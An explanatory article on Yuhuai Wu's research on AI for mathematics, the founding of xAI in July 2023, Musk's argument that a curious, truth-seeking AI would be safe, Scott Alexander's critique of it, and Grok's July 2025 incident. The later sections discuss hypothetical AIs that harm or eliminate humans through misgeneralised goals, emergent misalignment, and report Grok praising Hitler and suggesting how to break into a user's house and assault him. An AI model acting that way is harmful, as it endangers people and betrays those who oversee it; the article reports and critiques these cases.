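# Yuhuai Wu and the founding of xAI in July 2023

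## Before xAI: Wu's research on machines that do mathematics, to mid-2023

Yuhuai (Tony) Wu is a computer scientist who works on getting machines to do mathematics. He was one of eleven people who joined Elon Musk on the founding team of xAI, the artificial intelligence company Musk announced on 12 July 2023. Wu came from Google, where in 2022 he had worked on two quite different ways of using AI to solve mathematical problems.

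According to his home page in mid-2023, Wu took his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Roger Grosse and Jimmy Ba, did postdoctoral work at Stanford with Percy Liang and Jay McClelland, and joined N2Formal, a Google team led by Christian Szegedy. Szegedy also became a founder of xAI. Wu's early papers were mostly about other kinds of machine learning, and he contributed to AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft II at grandmaster level. From 2021, most of the papers listed on the page are about mathematics. Wu explained there that he was interested in machines that can reason, and that mathematics was the "starting point".

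### How a computer checks a proof

Both of Wu's approaches rely on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text. After training on hundreds of billions of words, a model can continue almost any passage, including one that ends in a question, so it can answer questions and write out reasoning. But this training doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is correct, and a model can write something that looks like a proof but has a gap in it.

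Formal proofs are a remedy for holes. A formal proof is a proof in a computer language so precise that a program can check every step, and the programs in which people write and check such proofs are called proof assistants. Lean and Isabelle are two of them. Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. In words, the proof is short: if *a* is twice some whole number *m*, and *b* is twice some whole number *n*, then *a* + *b* is twice *m* + *n*. In Lean it can look like this:

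```
theorem sum_even (a b : Int)
    (ha : ∃ m : Int, a = 2 * m)
    (hb : ∃ n : Int, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k : Int, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The first four lines state that if *a* and *b* are whole numbers and each is twice a whole number, then their sum is also twice a whole number. The last three lines prove this. They take *m* and *n* from the two assumptions, give *m* + *n* as the required number, and use a built-in routine called `omega` for the remaining arithmetic. Lean accepts this proof but would reject it if *m* + *n* were replaced with *m* × *n*.

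Suppose the translation from English had merged the two assumptions into one, `∃ m : Int, a = 2 * m ∧ b = 2 * m`, where ∧ means "and". Both numbers now equal 2 * *m*, so the theorem covers only the case in which *a* and *b* are equal. It is still true and easy to prove, and Lean will accept that proof too. Lean guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions as typed, but it has no access to the English sentence, so a person has to judge whether the typed statement means the same thing.

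Mathematicians have written a few famous results in this form, such as the four color theorem, but such projects usually take specialists many years. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical language into the language of a proof assistant, would remove much of that work. In 2020 Szegedy called successful autoformalization "a breakthrough for general AI", a remark quoted in *Towards Autoformalization of Mathematics and Code Correctness* (2023). The idea was that translation would turn the huge stock of human mathematics into problems whose solutions could be strictly checked. A prover could practice on those problems, and better provers and better translators would then improve each other in a feedback loop.

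### Translating competition problems into Isabelle

In May 2022 this was still mostly a hope, and the obvious obstacle was a shortage of data. The Archive of Formal Proofs, one of the largest collections of formal mathematics, was 180 megabytes, less than 0.18 percent of the training text of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. Almost no texts paired a theorem in English with the same theorem in Isabelle. Wu (the first author), Jiang and colleagues tried the translation anyway in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), using models that had not been trained for it.

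The researchers simply put a few examples into the prompt, each a problem in English followed by its Isabelle version, then added a new problem in English and let the model continue. Many competition problems ask for a number, but a theorem has to be a statement, so they added the correct answer to each question. In one school problem, girls line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and the question is how many would be left over in rows of four. The largest version of Google's model PaLM translated this into the statement that if *n* leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8, it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Two smaller versions of PaLM failed on the same problem. Codex correctly translated a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad.

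These cases were hand-picked, and Codex did less well in a systematic test. The team judged 38 of its translations of 150 random problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, to be perfect, or 25.3 percent. Its most common error was failing to match an everyday mathematical phrase to the Isabelle term for it. Codex often missed that "the greatest possible value" corresponds to a particular Isabelle function, and it translated "linear function" with a made-up term that Isabelle does not have. It did worse on university mathematics. Given the theorem that a product of compact spaces is compact, Codex confused products of spaces with products of numbers and of sets.

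In the second half of the paper, the team used Codex's translations to improve a theorem prover, even though only about one in four translations succeeded. Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the results were grammatical Isabelle. The team ran Thor, a theorem prover that Wu had also helped to build, on those 3,363. Thor found proofs for 782, and because Isabelle had checked each proof, the team could safely use them as new training material. The retrained prover found proofs for 1,011, and the team trained it once more. On the test problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems that people had formalized by hand, the success rate rose from 29.9 percent before the two rounds of training to 35.2 percent after them. The paper highlights the comparison with the previous best result, 29.6 percent, but the 5.3-point gain over the team's own starting prover better measures what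 the translated problems added.

About 86 percent of the translations were grammatical, but the check by hand suggests that only about a quarter were faithful. Many of the problems Thor was trained on therefore probably differed from the originals. This did little harm to the training, because a correct proof of a mistranslated theorem is still a correct proof and so a valid example to learn from. But such a proof would be useless to someone who wanted to know whether a particular published theorem was true.

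Specialists took the result as real but limited progress. In *Paper*, a discussion thread among users of Lean, Rute (2022) warned that autoformalization "is a really hard task" but called the new result "pleasantly surprising". Jason Rute had written an earlier paper with Wu, so he was a friendly reader. The autoformalization paper acknowledges that to translate a whole theory, a model would have to take in all of the theory's new definitions at once, while the models of 2022 could take in only a few thousand words.

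### Minerva: answers in ordinary language

A month later Google released Minerva, which did not use a proof assistant. Wu's part was smaller. He is eleventh of fourteen authors and is not among the nine listed as leading the work or making an equal main contribution. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) started from PaLM and trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from mathematical web pages and scientific preprints. Ordinary cleaning of web text tends to destroy formulas, so the team processed the pages in a way that preserved them. They describe this large, careful dataset as the paper's main novelty. Minerva answered questions by writing out solutions step by step, without a calculator or any other tool.

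Much of the final score came from majority voting, in which the researchers had the model write many solutions to each problem and chose the most common final answer. This works because wrong solutions tend to reach different answers, so the correct answer can win even when most attempts fail. For example, if 15 of 64 attempts reach the correct answer, 18, and the other 49 are scattered over thirty different numbers, the vote selects 18.

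| Test | PaLM, before the extra training | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% |

*Scores of the largest models, with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).*

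The best published score on MATH before Minerva was 6.9 percent, and Wu noted on his home page that forecasters had not expected a result like Minerva's until 2025. The team also gave Minerva the Polish national mathematics exam. The middle-sized, 62-billion-parameter model scored 57 percent, the national average for 2021, and the largest scored 65 percent. AI has since surpassed these results. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing research problem about maps between spaces, by finding a counterexample.

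The Minerva paper classifies the smallest model's mistakes on 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved. Of these mistakes, 82 came from faulty reasoning, 70 from faulty calculation, 22 from misunderstanding the question, 16 from relying on a false fact, and four from inventing a mathematical object. Even the largest model, which could solve competition problems, was unreliable at plain addition. The paper reports its accuracy as over 80 percent for 10-digit numbers and over 20 percent for 18-digit numbers.

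The model sometimes reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which the benchmark could not detect because it graded only the final answer. Wu and his co-authors therefore read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 questions. They estimated that about 8 percent of its correct answers rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning, rising to about 30 percent at the hardest level. They listed the lack of any automatic way to verify an answer as the first limitation of their approach, and noted that formal methods have such a check built in.

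Another result suggests how much a way to check solutions might have helped. When the 62-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions to each MATH problem, at least one reached the right answer for 84.5 percent of the problems. Some of those answers were lucky, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model had found a sound solution for more than 68 percent of the problems. Majority voting chose the right answer for only 43.4 percent, so for many problems the model had produced a correct solution that the vote rejected. The researchers concluded that a capable system should combine their approach with formal methods and with writing code, and Wu returned to that kind of combination at the launch of xAI.

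### Two results that predate or sit outside xAI

Wu had already worked on a way for a model to learn from its own written reasoning. In *STaR* (March 2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and Google had a model write out its reasoning on many questions. They kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer, retrained the model on it and repeated the cycle. Where the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. On a test of common-sense questions, a model with six billion parameters reached 72.5 percent, about the same as a model thirty times its size. Thor went through a similar loop two months later, but with a stricter filter, because Isabelle checks every step of a proof, whereas checking only the final answer can let bad reasoning through.

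*Nature* published the AlphaGeometry paper, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), on 17 January 2024, half a year after xAI's launch. Wu is the second of five authors, but the paper's listed affiliations are Google DeepMind and New York University, not xAI. The team avoided the shortage of formal proofs by generating 100 million geometry theorems, with proofs, from random figures. AlphaGeometry uses a rule-based engine to derive everything it can from the given figure. When the engine gets stuck, a language model proposes an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 14 for the engine alone and 10 for the best earlier method.

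On a page he put up later, Wu calls himself "Co-Founder of xAI" and then lists STaR, Minerva and AlphaGeometry among his work. A reader who doesn't check the dates could mistake them for xAI products.

### The "automated mathematician"

Wu was still at Google in February 2023, when he gave a talk called *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, which listed him as "Tony Wu of Google" (Wu, 2023). By July his home page listed him at "a stealth startup" and gave his aim as "creating an automated mathematician". That month he featured in a *New York Times* article by Siobhan Roberts on AI and mathematics. Semafor, summarizing the article in the week of xAI's launch, reported that Wu wanted to use machine learning to "solve mathematics" by building an AI that could work out theorems on its own.

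Szegedy shared this ambition. Semafor uses the phrase "automated mathematician" to describe the Google project he led. According to the *Times*, he first predicted that a computer would match the best human mathematicians at solving problems by 2029, and later moved the date up to 2026. *The AI Mathematician* (He, 2024), a set of lecture slides by the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He, gives 2030 as the year Szegedy expected computers to overtake people at proving theorems, and lists this as an "over-optimistic view".

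In the summer of 2023, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Semafor that AI could not yet do the reasoning that advanced theorems require, partly because there was so little formal mathematics to train on. He estimated that around ten million lines of it existed, while ChatGPT had learned from trillions of lines of ordinary language. Semafor suggested that xAI might build its own formal library.

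## The launch, 12 to 14 July 2023: who founded xAI and what Wu said

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, had incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 under the name X.AI. Sriram, Mehta and colleagues (2023) reported that the state filing named Musk as sole director and Birchall as secretary. That same month, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. In April he told Fox News that he was working on "TruthGPT", an alternative to OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out* (2023).

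Musk recruited researchers partly by offering them shares. People familiar with the offers told Semafor that he valued the company at $20 billion before it launched, a figure he had come up with himself. At that valuation, a 1 percent stake would be worth $200 million, though xAI had no product yet. Semafor did not report what Wu or any other founder received.

### The team and its list of achievements

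xAI's website went live on 12 July and named eleven people besides Musk. Metz and McBride (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* that all twelve were men and that most had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind.

| Founder | Background before xAI |
|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | Trained as a physicist; worked on AlphaStar at DeepMind and GPT-3.5 at OpenAI |
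| Manuel Kroiss | Engineer at DeepMind for six years, including on AlphaStar |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | AI for mathematics at Google |
| Christian Szegedy | Led Google's work on an "automated mathematician"; earlier known for research on computer vision |
| Jimmy Ba | Assistant professor at the University of Toronto; co-author of Adam, a standard method for training neural networks |
| Toby Pohlen | Researcher at DeepMind for six years |
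| Ross Nordeen | Built large computing systems at Palantir, Tesla and, briefly, Twitter |
| Kyle Kosic | Engineer on GPT-4 at OpenAI |
| Greg Yang | Studied the mathematics of very large neural networks at Microsoft Research |
| Guodong Zhang | Doctorate at Toronto; worked on training large neural networks at DeepMind |
| Zihang Dai | Doctorate at Carnegie Mellon; worked on the design of language models at Google |

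*Most of these details come from the founders' own introductions on 14 July.*

Wu had ties to at least four of the other founders. Szegedy had led his team at Google, Ba had co-supervised his doctorate, and Babuschkin and Kroiss had worked on AlphaStar, to which Wu also contributed.

On its launch page, xAI (2023) gave its goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe" and listed fifteen methods and systems that its team had "collectively" worked on, without saying who had worked on which. Wu had worked on four of them, all before xAI. He was first author of the papers on autoformalization and the Memorizing Transformer, a language model that can look up passages it has already processed. Szegedy co-authored both papers. Wu had smaller roles in Minerva and AlphaStar.

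Shortly after the announcement, Wu posted "Solve math and understand the universe" on Twitter, which Search Engine Journal reproduced. He had added his own goal of solving math to the company's goal of understanding the universe. The post doesn't make clear whether he expected solving math to lead to understanding the universe or considered it a separate aim.

### What Wu said on 14 July

Two days later the team held a public launch conversation, in audio, on Twitter Spaces. It lasted about 90 minutes, and about 34,000 people were listening when it began, according to the Press Herald. Musk opened with the company's purpose and his view that a curious, truth-seeking AI would be the safest kind, then asked the founders to introduce themselves.

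An automatic transcript on Readwise records what they said, with many errors. It has no speaker labels, but Wu's introduction, which is under 250 words, is easy to identify because each founder gives his name at the start and hands over to the next at the end. Nothing in the later discussion can safely be attributed to him.

Wu said his dream was "to tackle the most difficult problems in mathematics" with AI, and that he and Szegedy had become close friends and long-term collaborators because they shared it. He called the goal very ambitious, but said the previous year's breakthroughs had convinced them that they were "not far from our dream". He was "super hopeful" of achieving it with a talented team and "abundant resources".

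Wu was about to hand over to Ba when someone, apparently Musk, urged the founders to brag a little. Wu then gave two examples from 2022. One was Minerva, which he said had scored "higher than average high school students" in high school exams. The other was the translation of ordinary mathematics into formal mathematics, which he valued because it grounds facts and reasoning. He said xAI was now pursuing "almost a hybrid approach of these two".

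Wu's claim about exams rests on Poland's national mathematics exam, the only one on which the Minerva paper compares the model with students. The largest model scored 65 percent, and the national average was 57 percent. Wu was therefore right about that exam, although 65 percent is hardly a very high score. The model and the students may have sat different versions of the exam, since the average is from 2021 and the sample question printed in the paper comes from May 2022. Lewkowycz and colleagues, including Wu, also wrote in the paper that Minerva's performance was "still well below human performance". Listeners on 14 July heard only the more flattering statement, though both can be true if the written one refers to people who are good at mathematics.

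"Not far from our dream" was a much bigger claim, and the results of 2022 were not enough to establish it. Minerva had answered about half of a set of school competition problems, and Codex had translated about a quarter of such problems perfectly. Mathematicians had already solved all of these problems. Wu was betting that progress would stay fast and that more computing power would help. He had some reason for optimism about computing power. An industry insider told Semafor that Nvidia had promised Musk 20,000 AI chips over twelve months, half of what Musk had asked for.

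### How a "hybrid approach" can work

Wu didn't explain how the two lines of work would fit together, but Minerva's fluency and a proof assistant's strict checking complement each other.

Wu had already helped build one combination of the two. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that goes from an ordinary-language proof to a formal one. Wu and Guillaume Lample of Meta directed the project. Wu did not mention this paper at the launch, and xAI's own design may have been different.

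One of the problems it solved comes from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to show that the fraction (21*n* + 4)/(14*n* + 3) cannot be simplified for any natural number *n*, which means that the top and bottom never share a divisor greater than 1. The system works in three steps:

1. A language model drafts a proof in ordinary language. Minerva's draft used Euclid's method. Since 21*n* + 4 equals (14*n* + 3) + (7*n* + 1), any number that divides both the top and the bottom must also divide 7*n* + 1. And since 14*n* + 3 equals 2(7*n* + 1) + 1, that number must divide 1 as well, so it can only be 1.
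2. Codex turns the draft into a formal sketch, a chain of claims in the language of Isabelle with the justifications left out. Here the claims are the two equations, then the fact that 7*n* + 1 and 1 have no common divisor greater than 1, and then the conclusion.
3. An automated prover tries to justify each claim, first with eleven simple routines and then with Sledgehammer, a standard tool in Isabelle. If it fills every gap and Isabelle accepts the result, the theorem is proved. If even one gap remains, the attempt fails.

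The sketch is meant to divide the work between a language model, which can often suggest a long argument but makes mistakes in the details, and an automated prover, which is good at short steps but poor at finding a long argument. The team gave the system 100 attempts at each problem.

| Method | Share of miniF2F test problems proved |
|---|---|
| Automated prover alone | 20.9% |
| Sketches made without any draft | 34.0% |
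| Thor, retrained on translated problems | 35.2% |
| Sketches from drafts by the largest Minerva | 38.9% |
| Sketches from drafts by people | 39.3% |

*miniF2F is the benchmark on which Wu's team had earlier tested Thor.*

Most of the rise from 20.9 to 39.3 percent that Jiang and colleagues emphasize came from the sketches. Codex's sketches, written without a draft, took the prover to 34.0 percent. Minerva's drafts, which used the ordinary-language reasoning that Wu had praised, added about five points. The hybrid worked better than its parts, but the full system with Minerva beat the retrained Thor by less than four points.

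It mattered surprisingly little whether people or Minerva wrote the drafts, and Minerva's sometimes worked better. The system solved the 1959 problem from a Minerva draft but not from the human proof, perhaps because people skip steps that are obvious to them but too large for an automated prover. Minerva could also write 100 different drafts where the team had only one human proof. When the researchers doubled the number of attempts to 200, Minerva's drafts led to 209 proofs across all 488 problems and human ones to 203.

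The drafts didn't have to be correct either. The team read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to accepted formal proofs and found that only 29 were right. Another 16 contained a clear error, and five were nonsense that restated the conclusion. In 13 of these 21 flawed cases, the prover had mostly found its own proof, and in the other eight, Codex had left out or corrected the bad steps while writing the sketch. Isabelle accepts only valid proofs, so a flawed draft can still lead to a proven theorem, but an accepted proof is weak evidence that Minerva reasons well.

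The system had two limits that matter for Wu's larger aim. First, people had already written the formal statement of every miniF2F problem, so the system only had to find proofs and did not risk proving a mistranslated theorem. In research mathematics, someone would have to formalize the statements as well. Second, a stronger drafting model stopped helping. The largest Minerva has almost nine times as many parameters as the middle-sized one, but both led to 199 proofs with 100 attempts per problem. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the sketching and proving steps had become the bottleneck. If so, improving Minerva alone would not have taken this design much further.

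### Why start with mathematics?

Szegedy argued that mathematics leads to an understanding of the universe. He and Wu had swapped places in the running order so that he could make this argument first. Szegedy had spent seven years trying to build an AI as good at mathematics as any human. He called mathematics the language of pure logic, and argued that an AI that reasoned in it at a high level would show that it really understood things rather than just imitating people. He also expected the ability to be useful for programming and, in the long run, for physics.

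The first part of this is plausible if the test is strict enough. Minerva sometimes reached the right answer through bad reasoning, so a high score on final answers doesn't demonstrate understanding. A formal proof of a difficult new theorem would be much harder to produce by imitation. The step from mathematics to physics is less secure, and Szegedy offered no evidence for it in his short introduction. A proof can show what follows from a set of equations, but physicists need observations to find out whether the equations describe the world.

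Later in the conversation, a listener asked about chatbots that make things up, and another member of the team, whom the transcript does not identify, gave a more practical reason. The team member said that a computer can automatically verify a mathematical proof, and that xAI would try to extend this ability to "fuzzier areas". That would be valuable but difficult, because there is no equivalent of Isabelle for checking a news story or a medical claim.

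Greg Yang went further than Szegedy, describing mathematics as the language underlying all of reality and science. He said he wanted an AI that could create new mathematics and science as well as he could, or better. He also thought the mathematics of neural networks was at a turning point, which he compared to physics at the time of quantum theory and general relativity. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, reported the comparison as a sign of how bullish Musk's new employees were.

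Yang also suggested that studying neural networks could open new perspectives on a "theory of everything", according to a summary by xAI reproduced in the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*. This second route to physics did not depend on an AI mathematician. He reasoned that a large network, once simplified so that each layer only multiplies and adds, behaves roughly like the large tables of random numbers studied in random matrix theory. That theory has connections with the physics of elementary particles. Yang admitted that the idea was speculative and that he had nothing concrete yet.

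Wu made neither argument. On 14 July he spoke about solving hard problems in mathematics and left the universe to his colleagues.

### Kontorovich and the missing data

The scarcity of formal mathematics, the obstacle Alex Kontorovich described to Semafor, was part of a longer argument he had made in a lecture in June 2023. *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* (Kontorovich, 2023) starts with a doubt about language models. Everyone would be delighted if a model wrote a chorale that was 98 percent convincing as Bach, but he argued that a proof that is 98 percent correct may be worthless, because the missing 2 percent can be as hard as the original problem. If models learned to write papers that merely read well, mathematicians would have to referee thousands or millions of them to find the sound ones. He conceded that OpenAI, Google and others were working to prove him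 wrong about what language models could do alone.

Kontorovich's answer was to pair the language model with a proof assistant, but there was too little formal mathematics to train on. He put the supply at ten million data points, while leading language models had trillions, at least 100,000 times as many. His figure is very rough, because he let a data point be a byte, a line of code or a pair of matching lines. It is too low if the unit is bytes, since Isabelle's main archive alone held 180 million. Still, no reasonable way of counting closes the gap, and Kontorovich considered it obvious that people alone would never write a trillion lines.

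Kontorovich concluded that AI would have to do much of the formalizing, starting with results that people had already proved. Szegedy had proposed this in 2020, and Wu had been working on it. Kontorovich cited Wu's autoformalization paper and *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* among the efforts he wanted to see more of. His medium-term goal was a chatbot that takes a question in plain language, goes back and forth with Lean, and returns an answer with a formal certificate. This is very close to Wu's hybrid, and the two men differed mainly over how soon it could be achieved.

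*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* suggests one way around the shortage. The team wrote only 20 example sketches by hand and showed Codex three at a time, relying otherwise on what the models had learned from ordinary text and code. The method solved only about two in five school competition problems. In January 2026, *AI for Mathematics* still gave a "severe scarcity of high-quality formal data" as the reason language models reasoned less well in formal languages than in ordinary ones.

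The first goal on Kontorovich's list was far more ambitious. It was an AI that solves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. In 2023 he called this goal "distant science fiction". Musk cited the same problem in the launch conversation, saying that nothing should count as AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, and that he had yet to see a solution to the Riemann hypothesis.

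## The mission of July 2023: understanding the universe as a plan for safe AI

xAI's stated mission, "to understand the true nature of the universe", does not mention safety, but in the launch conversation Musk presented it as a way to make AI safe. According to the transcript on Readwise, he said that xAI would build "a good AGI" whose purpose was to understand the universe, and that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking".

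Someone on the call brought up the complaint that the mission was vague. Musk replied that he thought the goal was "actually really clear", because understanding the universe is the entire purpose of physics. He listed open questions, including dark energy, the nature of gravity, and why nobody has found any sign of aliens in a universe almost 14 billion years old. McBride and Metz quoted his blunter version of the mission: "What the hell is really going on?" These examples give an idea of what xAI hoped to find out, but don't explain why an AI that found it out would be safe.

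### The truth-seeking argument

Musk made the case for safety in scattered remarks. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. xAI can build an AI whose basic goal is to understand the universe.
2. That AI will find humanity more interesting than humanity's absence.
3. So it will preserve humanity.
4. Programming an AI with a moral code instead is risky, because the code can flip into its opposite.
5. Physical truth has no opposite to flip into, so truth is a safer goal than morality.

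Musk did not state the first step, though the conclusion depends on it. He supported the second by comparing Earth with Mars. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that to a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said he was a huge fan of Mars but found it much less interesting than an Earth with humans on it.

He called the danger in step 4 the "Waluigi problem", after Luigi's opposite in Nintendo's Super Mario games. A model that learns what Luigi is like also learns most of what it needs to play Waluigi. Musk thought physics avoided this problem because there is no such thing as "not physics".

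Musk also warned against training an AI to lie. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take its crew to a monolith without telling them about it. As Musk read the story, HAL concludes that it should kill the crew and deliver their bodies. He feared that companies were creating a similar conflict by training AI to be "politically correct" instead of saying what it "actually thinks is true".

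Three days after the launch conversation, the blogger Scott Alexander published a reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). His two main objections were that the plan wouldn't work and that, if it did, the result would be bad.

### Would a curious AI look after people?

Alexander answered that biologists are very interested in fruit flies, but their interest seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, he wrote, and then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Or the AI might decide that the efficient way to study people was to scan them, get rid of the originals and run simulations.

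These scenarios are deliberately lurid, but they show that an AI could find people interesting without treating them well. The comparison is also too narrow, because humanity may well be more interesting than bare rock, but a superintelligence would have other options. Dwarkesh Patel made this point to Musk on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, saying that people were "not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into".

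Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, and would destroy the chance to see how humanity develops. This is a decent reply to one objection, that happy, free people are not an efficient way of producing truths. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, raised this objection in the book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. An AI with the resources of a galaxy would need very little of what it has to keep some people around. The reply is weaker for an AI that still has only the Earth to work with, and it doesn't address the fruit fly example.

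Patel also pointed out that people try to understand the universe without trying to spread chimpanzees through it. Musk responded that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set up protected zones for them. This precedent is uncomfortable because chimpanzees in a reserve have no say in their future, and people have kept other chimpanzees in laboratories.

By this point Musk was claiming less than the five steps suggest. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and that he didn't expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves. He had also added the argument that nobody can understand the universe without existing, so an AI with xAI's mission would want intelligence to spread and last. But that intelligence need not be human, as Patel noticed when he called understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans three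 "distinct vectors". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called Musk's ideas "confused at best" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026).

### Can anyone build a curious AI?

Alexander's other main objection is to step 1, and it would apply even if curiosity were a perfect goal. Developers shape an AI's behavior largely through reinforcement learning, rewarding some actions and penalizing others. They can see what the AI does, but many different goals can produce the same behavior during training.

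Suppose xAI rewards an AI whenever it acts curious, and the AI goes off to uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. It passes every test. Alexander gives several goals that it might have picked up:

- It wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it could destroy the solar system, since an empty one leaves nothing unknown.
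- It is curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It might ban people from having children, who would only complicate the picture.
- It is drawn to complexity as information theory defines it. It might replace people with random noise.

The last goal sounds odd, but it follows from a standard definition of a text's complexity as the length of the shortest program that would print it. A page of English has patterns that make it fairly predictable, so the program can be shorter than the page. A page of random letters usually has no such patterns, so the program has to contain more or less the whole page. By this measure the random page is more complex, even though most people would rather read the English one.

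Alexander said that xAI was no worse off here than any other company, because nobody could reliably install a goal in an AI. But he thought aiming for obedience had practical advantages. Developers can test an obedient AI on ordinary office work long before it becomes dangerous, and ask it to help with alignment research. They can also change their minds. If Musk orders an obedient AI to be maximally curious and it starts dissecting people, he can tell it to stop.

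Musk wanted this kind of control for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In the launch conversation he said that the robot must have a hard-coded off switch that no update from the internet could alter, but he didn't explain why a superintelligence would have less need for one.

### Is morality easier to invert than truth?

In the Waluigi theory, what a model learns is a direction in a mathematical space. If a list of numbers *v* stands for Luigi's character, then −*v* stands for the opposite, and a small disturbance might flip the sign. Alexander found little evidence that this happens. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard to be anti-Nazi, and he had never seen the training backfire. When he had the model praise one historical figure after another and then asked about Hitler, it refused.

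Later research gives the worry a little more support. In *No, Grok, No* (2025), Mowshowitz describes emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as computer code, can start giving harmful answers elsewhere, even pro-Nazi ones. A model's good behavior might therefore fail all at once. But the researchers got this result by training on bad examples, so it doesn't show that teaching a model good values also teaches it bad ones.

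Even if the theory is right, it doesn't favor Musk's plan. Alexander pointed out that curiosity could flip too, leaving an AI that prefers boring moon dust to interesting cities. Steps 4 and 5 also compare a goal with a set of facts. Musk is right that the facts of physics have no rival version, but an AI's goal of finding or reporting them can fail like any other goal, and an AI would need to know the truth to lie well.

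Alexander still felt "deep affection" for the plan. He thought understanding the universe was an admirable goal for an AI as long as it wasn't the whole alignment strategy, and he acknowledged that the plan might be a first draft. He also shared Musk's discomfort with programming in one group's morality. He thought an AI with exactly the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 could permanently end moral progress, even if those values were mostly sound. He gave Musk credit for not wanting to be a dictator, but noted that whoever picks an AI's permanent goal is still deciding for everyone.

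### Grok in July 2025

Two years later, the critics could cite xAI's chatbot Grok as an example. Grok answers questions publicly on X, formerly Twitter. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Around the same time, the company changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each question. Fortune (2025) reported that the new prompt included instructions to assume that subjective views in the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that Grok could substantiate. On 8 July, according to Jewish Insider, Grok spent hours posting praise of Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting him.

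Yudkowsky and Soares blame the line about political incorrectness. They think the "truth-seeking" plan failed for the most basic reason they had given: "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI."

xAI blamed different instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation, which is that an update late on 7 July accidentally brought back some old instructions in the software that runs Grok on X. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI picked out three lines as the cause. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Grok therefore echoed the extremism in the threads it joined. The update was live for 16 hours. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told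 members of Congress that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and called the episode "a bug, plain and simple".

Some outside evidence fits this account, though the company's case rests largely on its own tests. Mowshowitz, writing before xAI explained itself, noted reports that Grok still behaved normally in private chats, as one would expect if the fault lay in the X bot's instructions. He was sure the line about political incorrectness would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation. But he also suspected xAI had retrained the model, which Lim later denied.

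If xAI is right, Grok was following instructions to match other people's tone, so its posts are rather weak evidence about the argument that a truth-seeking AI, one that really wanted to understand the universe, would spare humanity. On that account, they do show that a few careless sentences could override whatever commitment to truth the company had trained into Grok. On the day of the posts, Grok's account still said that "xAI is training only truth-seeking", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. The posts are also awkward for Alexander's preferred approach, since Musk himself said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

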